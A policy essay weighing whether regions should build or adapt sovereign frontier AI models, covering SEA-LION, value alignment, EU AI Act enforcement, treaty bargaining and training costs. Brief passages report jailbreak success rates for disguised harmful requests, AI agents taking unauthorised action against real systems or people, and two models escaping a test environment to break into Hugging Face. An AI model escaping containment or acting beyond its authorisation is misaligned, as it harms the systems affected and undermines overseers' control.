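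Chae and colleagues tested model safety by disguising ten harmful requests in 75 ways each. The disguised requests succeeded against Llama3-8B 15.6% of the time, and against its Thai and Nordic versions two to three times as often. The study used only one method of attack, but a developer that retrains a model for cultural fit needs to test the model's safeguards again.

### Singapore adapts other countries' models

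AI Singapore, a national programme, has made several generations of a model family called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network), and has repeatedly changed the foreign model it builds on. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, covering 11 languages. The fourth generation used Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). The latest version, which AI Singapore describes in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), is built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. In effect, AI Singapore keeps its own training data, methods and tests, and applies them to whichever open model suits it.

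AI Singapore built the larger of the two new models by continuing to pre-train a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia on 33.5 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, translations, reasoning and code. Post-training combined worked examples with a form of distillation in which SEA-LION generated answers and a bigger Nvidia model supplied its own predictions for each token. AI Singapore then merged the result with Nvidia's original weights.

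On SEA-HELM, a set of tests that AI Singapore developed with native speakers, the average score rose from 49 to 63 out of 100. Tamil rose from 22 to 56 and Burmese from 5 to 31, while Indonesian, which Nvidia's model already handled well, gained only two points. Scores for cultural understanding rose in all seven languages. The smaller, 30-billion-parameter model did less well. Its cultural score fell from 10 to 3 in Tamil and stayed at zero in Burmese.

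The computing was cheap. The reported runs for the larger model add up to about 8,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, or a few tens of thousands of dollars at typical rental prices. Training Mistral's Large 4 from scratch took nearly 6 million chip-hours on faster chips. The Singaporean figure leaves out data, salaries and failed experiments, so a whole project of this kind costs much more.

SEA-LION is good evidence that a region can get language skills and cultural knowledge this way. It is weaker evidence about political or moral values, because SEA-HELM mostly doesn't measure them. A model trained to prefer an Nvidia teacher model's writing may pick up some of the teacher's attitudes along with its grammar. A government concerned about this would need a different teacher or more work by its own people.

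### Would training from scratch go deeper?

A home laboratory would pre-train on much the same internet text as everyone else. This weakens a reply that supporters of building could make, that models learn values in pre-training and adaptation changes only the surface. English made up roughly 92 to 95% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3, according to Chae and colleagues, and no European language could replace that much text. Singh and Sengupta ask whether a model is sovereign if it learns foreign norms and ideology from its data. Even avoiding foreign-language text may not be enough, since Chae and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Naous and others, in which models trained only on Arabic text still showed Western biases.

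Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that adapting an existing model can shift its viewpoint a long way. The two models furthest towards conservative nationalism were Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia. Jais's developers trained it from scratch, while Silma's adapted Google's Gemma, yet they ended up in the same part of the chart. Some of their distance from the other models probably comes from being questioned in Arabic, and two models are a small sample.

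A shift in answers about politicians may not carry over to a model's other behaviour. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a leading laboratory with full control over its model has this problem, a ministry adapting someone else's model will have it too. So will a new laboratory that trains from scratch, since it would use similar methods to shape its model's character.

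The usual way of collecting human feedback is also badly suited to teaching a model a region's values. Yao and colleagues looked at 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects in which people explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. Hiring thousands of Europeans to pick the better of two answers would therefore teach a model mostly to be helpful. Yao and colleagues had more success when they asked people to rank the values at stake in a situation before writing an answer.

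In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own*, Cyron and Jitsev offer a better reason for training from scratch. They argue that a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, which are hard to work out from the weights. A region that downloads a model therefore cannot be sure how it will behave, and could miss a bias that appears only in unusual situations. They think that assessing frontier models properly requires people who have built some.

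Model weights do reveal little. Knowing the whole training recipe would help researchers trace where a bias came from, though it would not tell them everything, since even Anthropic has found it difficult to fully explain how its own models work. Much of this research could also use a smaller model with published data and methods. But the worrying behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so this is a real argument for building at the frontier, but one that is hard to weigh.

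### Whose values, and who decides

The term "European values" is vague. The EU's founding treaty lists human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, which most American laboratories would also endorse. Disagreements arise over how to apply these values to particular cases, even within Europe. Belgium and the Netherlands allow euthanasia and Poland forbids it, so any single "European" answer to a question about euthanasia would conflict with some Europeans' values.

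Yao and colleagues found that, in Asia, groups of different age, sex, region or ethnicity within a country differed by 0.306 points on average on one questionnaire, compared with 0.354 between countries. Averages for small groups are noisier, which inflates the first figure somewhat, but a model tuned to a national average would still miss a good deal of the variation within the country. When models imitated a culture, their answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people, and in Singapore they were closer to those of the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities than to those of smaller groups. The models also tended to reproduce what people believed their community thought, which differed slightly from what those people thought themselves.

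Someone has to choose the model's values, and each candidate has drawbacks. If the government chooses, the model may express the state's views instead of the population's. A South Korean model that followed official policy would call Dokdo Korean, and a Japanese one would presumably call it Japanese. Both would be home-built, but at most one could be right. Buyl and colleagues warn that governments could use models as political instruments. A model whose views changed after every election would also be poorly suited to preserving national values.

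In a federal country, it isn't clear which government should choose a model's values. Singh and Sengupta note that India's central government owns the AI infrastructure, while decisions about language and what is culturally acceptable often belong to the states. Sri Lanka has no official statement of national values, so *LKValues* (2026) used a public survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English to choose 40 values for training and testing models. This is more democratic than letting engineers decide, but the list doesn't specify what a model should do when two values conflict.

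Yew and colleagues worry that firms selling "sovereign" AI will get to define what the word means. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told governments that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Nvidia sells the chips for such projects, and in Singapore's case it also supplied the starting model and the teacher model.

### Variety, smaller languages and control over changes

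Some reasons for building a model do not depend on finding a single set of regional values. Buyl and colleagues, drawing on the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, suggest that competing viewpoints are healthier than a search for one neutral model. A European model could be worth having just because it was different, even if it represented no one exactly. But people would have to want to use it, which is less likely if it is much weaker than its rivals. It would also have to be different in practice, and many local models start from the same few open ones. Two of the Russian models that Didenko and colleagues studied, T-lite and A-vibe, have the same number and width of layers as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which suggests that their makers started from it.

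For speakers of smaller languages, the benefits are easier to see. Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model was close to useless in Burmese until AI Singapore adapted it, and a large company has little commercial reason to fix that. Adaptation has a technical limit, though, because developers normally fix the vocabulary of a model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, before pre-training. Nemotron's tokenizer cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Those languages therefore cost more to process and fill the model's working memory sooner, and extra training text cannot fully make up for it. A developer that trained from scratch could choose a better tokenizer, even if its model were far from the frontier.

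The third reason is control over later changes. The developer of a closed model can alter its behaviour at any time, and foreign customers have to accept the result. A region that adapts a downloaded model avoids this until it moves to the next release, which includes whatever the maker has changed. AI Singapore has to check its model's behaviour again each time it switches to a new base model. A domestic developer could keep its choices from one generation to the next.

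That advantage lasts only as long as someone maintains it. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, training on user feedback and connections to outside services can gradually introduce foreign dependence into a domestic model. The developer's own priorities may also change, as they have at other laboratories founded on stated values. A government that wants lasting influence over a model's behaviour would need staff who can test every new version and a legal right to object before the developer releases it.

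## The argument from influence: does owning a frontier model buy a say in the rules?

The third argument for building is that a region must own frontier AI to have a say in the rules for it. Behind this argument is a worry about other developers' models, which a home-built model would not make safer, whatever its values. If an American or Chinese system helps a terrorist or escapes its developer's control, the damage could reach Europe, Japan or Brazil just as easily.

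In *CERN for AI*, subtitled "The EU's seat at the table", the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls for the EU to set up a shared public laboratory. CFG points out that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI reliably safe. It argues that the EU "cannot gamble on foreign, profit-driven companies to solve this problem", and it doesn't expect regulation alone to solve it either.

That is a good reason to fund safety research. The claim that building a frontier model would give a region a say in the rules also assumes that developers and their home governments decide the rules, and that they would let a new developer join them.

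It also matters whom the region hopes to influence. The region might want companies to change how they test their models, another government to pass a law, or several governments to sign an agreement. A laboratory could help with one of these and be useless for another.

### Influence over companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a laboratory can change its rivals' behaviour. A careful company publishes its safety methods and others copy them. Its good practices also attract researchers, so competitors have to match them or lose staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

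This is a founder's account of his own company, but the mechanism is believable. The mechanism is less helpful to a region starting from behind. Amodei says the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A European laboratory a year behind would have less pull on researchers, and one that caught up would speed up the field further.

Britain has some influence over AI companies without owning a laboratory. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations began two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the industry to a meeting in Scotland. The principles are voluntary, and companies give up little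 by signing such commitments.

The UK AI Security Institute is a better example. Developers let it test their models, and in July it disclosed nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Few governments can find out such things for themselves. But the institute's help with testing did not earn Britain an exemption from Washington's June export order.

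### What the EU can demand of foreign developers

The EU had no leading AI laboratory when it passed its AI Act in 2024. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If the model is powerful enough to carry systemic risk, the company must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

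These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order changes, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

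The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

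The Commission has much less power over what happens before a model reaches Europe. The Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the EU market, so it hardly covers a model that a company trains and uses only internally in California. The Commission cannot stop an American company from training a more dangerous model or make it train more slowly.

It may also be slow to learn of problems. In July, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, Yicai reported. The Commission has since gained its enforcement powers, but it may struggle to use them fully. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

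The Commission's recall power is also awkward to use, because withdrawing a leading American model would take it away from European hospitals and companies. Advocates of a home-built model fear that Washington will do the same. The more Europe depends on a model, the harder it is to threaten its maker with a ban. A good domestic substitute would make the threat more credible.

A law that applies only in the EU can still change products elsewhere. When the EU tightened its privacy law, many companies rebuilt their data systems once and used them worldwide, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this will happen with AI. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. But Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that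 making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Both can be right, depending on the rule. A company can easily add a stricter filter for European users, but it won't train a second frontier model for them. The EU therefore has the most influence abroad when it sets requirements for training or pre-release testing.

Leicht is more pessimistic. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks repeated delays have weakened the Act, enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI. He is partly right about the delays, since the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. But its powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

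### What twenty middle powers have put into law

The EU is unusual in legally requiring developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues looked in twenty jurisdictions for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents, and found no such requirement outside the EU. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

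Most of the binding laws do not define general-purpose AI. The bans cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so the authorities usually cannot intervene until someone misuses it. Several countries have bodies that can test models, but almost none can act on what they find.

The sample leaves out the United States and China, so it cannot show that hosting a developer leads to better rules, even though the result appears to support the seat-at-the-table argument. California hosts both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet its 2025 law has some of the same gaps. For example, it does not require developers to report near misses. The jurisdiction with the strongest rules in the sample also has no frontier developer, but it has 450 million people whom AI companies want as customers.

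Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for model providers in the sample, and may soon test how much market power a government needs to make large developers comply. If the developers do comply, a government may need less than the EU has. If they ignore the rules or leave, owning a small laboratory would probably not have helped.

### The autumn of 2026 in Washington

The best evidence that builders make the rules comes from the United States. In September, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that Washington coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over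 the pace of frontier development. The law would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

OpenAI published its own plan on 30 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman called for a commitment from "every frontier lab", Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

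OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, between Amodei's two essays. All the companies that signed are American. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

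A region without a laboratory had no part in the accord, but a European laboratory might not have been invited either. The US president called the meeting and invited companies under his own government's authority. Nvidia matters mainly as the supplier of chips, so its inclusion also shows that a company can take part for reasons other than its models.

Companies with a say in the rules don't always get the rules they want, either. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the world's leading laboratories, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his plan was received coldly outside the company. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, but that this could change when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January. If it does, American voters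 will have done more to change the rules than another laboratory could.

China's experience better supports the argument that owning a frontier model brings a say in the rules. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China in particular, and the White House has already agreed on a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. China's laboratories are surely part of the reason. But China is also a nuclear power with the world's second-largest economy, so a middle power could build a good model and still not get the same treatment.

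### Red lines and inspectors

Some AI safety advocates think a new laboratory is a distraction. In their view, the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research by another developer would not fix. They want governments to agree on red lines, meaning things that no developer may build or let its AI do, and then create a body to check compliance. That body would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

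They also point out that "CERN for AI" can mean a merger of the leading companies into one international project or a new laboratory trying to catch up with them. The merger might make AI much safer, but hardly anyone expects the companies to do it. Governments might fund a new laboratory, but that would leave the existing race in place.

The heads of the leading laboratories have called for international oversight. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured a body like the IAEA, while Amodei spoke of enforced red lines. The US government took the opposite position, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarised its delegation's message as "the rejection of global governance".

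Nuclear history is only a partial guide to an AI agreement. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, whereas advocates of an AI agreement often suggest agreeing on red lines first and building the institution afterwards. More importantly, the treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. An AI agreement would have to put inspectors into the most powerful countries, because the frontier laboratories are there.

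Britain is nevertheless seeking an international agreement on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the country as an "honest broker" during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting the agreement ahead of its own AI law.

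A country without a competing laboratory may be a more convincing broker, since it has less to gain from where the limits are set. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, and a broker cannot force either to sign.

### What a region can offer in return

One reply to the treaty advocates is that a state with nothing to give up has little to bargain with. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles because each wanted the other to have fewer. A country with no frontier model cannot offer to slow down in return for others doing the same.

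Ireland's part in the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a country without a technology can get rules for it onto the agenda, but has much less control over their terms. Ireland had no nuclear weapons programme, but it started the campaign at the United Nations that led to the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote most of the text.

Countries that could have built nuclear weapons had more to bargain with, because other countries valued their promise not to build them. In AI, this favours the latency that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose for Europe, where a region keeps the people and machines needed to build a model without running a frontier laboratory. Other bargaining assets include access to a large market, skilled testers and, for a few countries, control of a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. The EU has all of these, while Peru has very few.

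A region could also build a laboratory as something to bargain with. The laboratory would have to be good enough for the leaders to want it slowed, and the government would have to be willing to slow it. The government might not stay willing. Mistral lobbied for lighter rules on general-purpose models while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and a laboratory that had cost taxpayers tens of billions of euros would have even more to protect.

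### Whether one more developer helps or hinders a slowdown

A new developer gives one more government a reason to ask for special terms, but the strength of that reason depends on the kind of limit. Under a ceiling on capability, like Altman and Brockman's, the leaders would reach the limit first and the newcomer could keep going until it caught up, so it should be happy to sign. Under an equal delay, the newcomer would stay behind, and its government would probably ask for an exemption. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years. If Europe got a similar concession on AI, China would presumably want one too.

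A public laboratory could also help if its government wanted limits. It could accept them early and show that inspections need not expose trade secrets. This would be more persuasive coming from a laboratory near the frontier than from a government that has no models to inspect.

Checking compliance at one more site should not be very hard, because a frontier training cluster uses too much electricity for a developer to hide it easily. Inspectors would have more trouble measuring what a model can do, but they would have that problem even without the extra laboratory.

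Open weights are a bigger problem. If the new laboratory published its models' weights, as Mistral does with Large 4, no inspector could later find and delete every copy. An agreement that included such a developer would need rules on releasing models as well as on training them.

Every extra member also makes an agreement a little more likely to fail. Suppose each of ten developers has a 95% chance of keeping its promises, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and an eleventh developer lowers it to 57%. In reality, a developer that sees a rival cheating is more likely to cheat too, so one unreliable newcomer could do more damage than these figures suggest, although a reliable one would do very little.

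The timing is also bad for a region that hopes to gain a say in the talks by building a model. Leicht estimates that even a joint project would take about two years, and Britain's G20 presidency ends in December 2027. If governments negotiate seriously next year, the new laboratory will still be unfinished, and its sponsors will be reluctant to accept limits that could stop it before it has produced anything.

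## What reaching the frontier would cost, and what regional programmes have built

When people quote a price for an AI model, they usually mean the cost of the final training run, which produces the model that goes on sale. For the leading models, that run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in chips and electricity. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. A large European country could afford that, but a laboratory also has to pay for experiments, data centres, staff and serving users, and then pay again for the next model.

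### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before a developer commits to a big training run, it trains many smaller models to see which ideas work, generates artificial data, and trains some models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went on the final runs of models it released. The share was 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong.

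These figures are rough, and the Chinese ones rest on assumptions about chip rental prices and how efficiently the companies used their chips. Still, the figures for three very different companies fall in a fairly narrow range. A government with a quote for one training run can expect the whole research computing bill to be four to ten times as large.

### Data centres, users and staff

A typical American AI data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With the upfront costs spread over time, Epoch AI puts the total yearly cost at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier should plan for closer to three years, because its rivals will be replacing their equipment.

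The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is slightly more than all the AI compute in the European Union. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. A data centre of this size takes about two years to build.

Renting is quicker but expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's older Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A newcomer would bid against companies that can use revenue from existing customers to pay the rent.

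Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research, $2.7 billion on running its models for users, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Spending has since risen, with nearly $10 billion going to compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still made an operating loss that quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. A regional laboratory could start with far fewer users and so spend less on running its models, but it would have little revenue to cover its other costs.

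In 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing the leading models they studied. Salaries are now a smaller share because spending on computing has grown much faster than headcounts. But a newcomer still has to persuade experienced researchers to leave companies whose shares may make them rich.

### What four years of keeping up would cost

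The cost of a leading training run is still rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's November figures. Developers use about five times as much training compute each year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance, which implies that costs rise a little over threefold.

Other estimates are lower. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Poleg's estimate of a tenfold rise since GPT-4 works out at about twofold a year. These numbers may be lower partly because companies publish little about their newest models, so the most expensive training runs may be missing from the data.

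The difference matters a great deal to a government planning several years ahead. If the first year's run costs C and the cost rises by a factor of g each year, four years of runs cost

C × (1 + g + g² + g³)

The table assumes that a region starts with a $300 million run and trains one leading model a year. The last column multiplies the total by ten to include experiments, using the ratio Denain and Wu found for OpenAI.

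| Growth in cost per year | Run in year 4 | Four runs | With experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $2.4 billion | $4.5 billion | $45 billion |
| 2.4-fold | $4.1 billion | $6.9 billion | $69 billion |
| 3.5-fold | $12.9 billion | $17.9 billion | $179 billion |

At the fastest rate, the fourth year accounts for 72% of the total cost and the first for less than 2%, so a parliament that approved the first run would have approved almost none of the total. It could stop after a year or two, but its model would be behind by the following year.

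Costs cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for very long. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, and expects the leading laboratories will have to slow down within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A slowdown would help a newcomer because the frontier would advance more slowly, but a region that waited for one would start further behind.

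### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a joint project by the EU, Canada and Australia would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Leicht warns that the data centre figures in particular might be off by a lot, though they are probably of the right order of magnitude.

| Part of the budget | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
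| Keeping voters on side: cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and similar | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Borrowed and rented computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Energy, power stations and grid connections | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the programming | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The chips and data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, including cooling. At Epoch AI's price for a typical American site, that capacity would cost about $165 to $200 billion. Leicht's figure is higher because the coalition would be inexperienced and buying in a tight market. Both reasons are plausible, though a premium of 50% or more is a guess.

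Some of the smaller estimates look inaccurate. Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the stated pay of $5 to $8 million a year they would cost $3 to $5 billion over four years. The $3 billion for energy would cover only about one year of full operation at American electricity prices. Correcting these estimates would not change the total much. The $80 billion for political support is uncertain enough to change it more, because nobody knows how much spending it would take to keep voters in a dozen or more countries behind the project. Leicht points out that governments might spend some of this money anyway.

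The project's power needs are a reason to spread it over several countries. Based on percentages in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 5 to 6 gigawatts would be 15 to 18% of Britain's generating capacity, 8 to 10% of France's and 4 to 5% of Japan's. Leicht would divide the sites among places with spare power, such as Scandinavia, Iberia, France and Australia.

Leicht thinks that a project starting with a tenth of the money would look like another European also-ran, and that top researchers wouldn't leave their jobs for it. The United States could also draw members away one at a time by offering them data centres or exemptions from export controls if they left. The coalition would therefore collect the money on the first day and not refund members that quit. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht guessed that starting six months later would add at least $100 billion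 to the cost, because chips would be scarcer, the leaders' AI agents would be further ahead, and Washington would be more alert. That was in June, so by this reckoning the cost is now about $600 billion.

Rich countries could raise $500 billion. Spread over four years, it is about 0.5% of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia each year, and Germany alone approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026 alone. Much of that is for cloud customers, so one laboratory would not have to match it. At its present rate, Anthropic would spend about $160 billion on compute over four years.

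Leicht nevertheless thinks that probably no treasury would happily pay its share. A finance minister would be borrowing for a project that has no customers lined up and no clear way to recover the money, and that voters or the US government could stop at any time. Governments do sometimes pay for things that may never make a profit, such as Airbus and military aircraft, but in those cases they had a much better idea of what they were buying.

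Announcing the interview, Reed wrote that Leicht thinks middle powers should band together and build their own frontier models. In the interview itself, Leicht was much more guarded and was "not sold" on starting now. Leicht would rather allies specialise in what they do well and trade it for access to American models, and would switch to building only if such deals failed and governments were willing to pay. In a reply to the essay, published in *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj adds that a coalition able to hold together for this project could bargain for access first, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

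### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's largest computing plan is much smaller than Leicht's. On 30 July 2026, the European Commission invited companies to bid on building seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. The EU is offering €10 billion of public money, according to the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the power of the data centres now operating in the EU, according to ChinaTechNews's *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026).

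Only about €1 billion of this money had been committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts the EU's contribution at €5 billion and France's at €100 million, so national governments presumably have to find most of the other half of the public money.

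Even the full €30 billion, about $34 billion, probably wouldn't pay for seven clusters of 100,000 chips. Together they would need roughly 0.9 to 1.3 gigawatts, which would cost $35 to $48 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. With current Nvidia chips, they would have about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has today. Meta expects more than twice that at Hyperion by the start of 2028, when the European sites may still be under construction.

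A gigafactory could still help a European developer a great deal, because it would have 25 times as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4. But a developer would benefit this much only if it could use a whole site for months at a time, and the private investors putting up two thirds of the money may prefer to rent the chips to many customers. Leicht cites the gigafactories as an example of a good idea that the Commission weakened.

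The Commission has also supported the training of a model directly. Its Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered time on the EU's public supercomputers to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, and a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won. The most powerful of those machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class, which is under 2% of Colossus 2's capacity, and scientists in many other fields use it too. The winner could produce a useful European model with this computing time, but it won't be enough to reach the frontier.

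### What Mistral achieved on a small budget

Mistral's Large 4 is better evidence of what Europe can do because it has already been built. Training the trillion-parameter model took nearly 6 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $17 to $29 million at an assumed rental price of $3 to $5 an hour. If final training runs take up the same share of research computing at Mistral as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, all the work behind the model cost perhaps $75 to $300 million in compute, which is low for a model of this size.

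It also shows how far Mistral has to go. The 4,000 chips amount to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI had access to some 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Large 4 took about as much training compute as outside estimates give for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Large 4 is much more capable than GPT-4 because methods have improved since then, but the leading laboratories have those improved methods too, and far more chips.

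In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cyber security was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Mistral presented Large 4 as a return towards the open-weight frontier, so its lag behind the best closed models in cyber security is probably longer. Lags in other subjects may differ.

### South Korea and the meaning of "from scratch"

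In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to share about 530 billion won ($390 million) of support. It planned to review the teams regularly and drop the weaker ones. The programme's target was a model that performs at least 95% as well as the best foreign ones.

The early results were respectable but fell well short of that target. In January 2026, LG's K-EXAONE, which has 236 billion parameters, scored 32 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, when the leading model scored about 50. It ranked seventh among open-weight models. This was good value, since the whole competition's budget was less than a tenth of what OpenAI had spent on research computing in 2024.

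The ministry wanted models that Koreans had built from scratch, and the teams soon argued about what that meant. On New Year's Day 2026, the head of another Korean start-up accused Upstage of deriving its model from one of Z.ai's, because some of the two models' weights looked alike. Upstage showed its training records in public the next day, and the accuser later apologised. Naver's model processed images with a component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said this was a standard part attached to its own core. Two weeks later the ministry dropped Naver over this, and also dropped NC AI.

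A developer can borrow a published design, code or trained weights, and every developer borrows designs such as the transformer. The ministry did not accept borrowed weights, and expected a team to train its own from scratch. The rule is sensible for a programme meant to teach Korean engineers how to train models. It makes less difference to security of supply, because Alibaba cannot take back a component that Naver has already downloaded.

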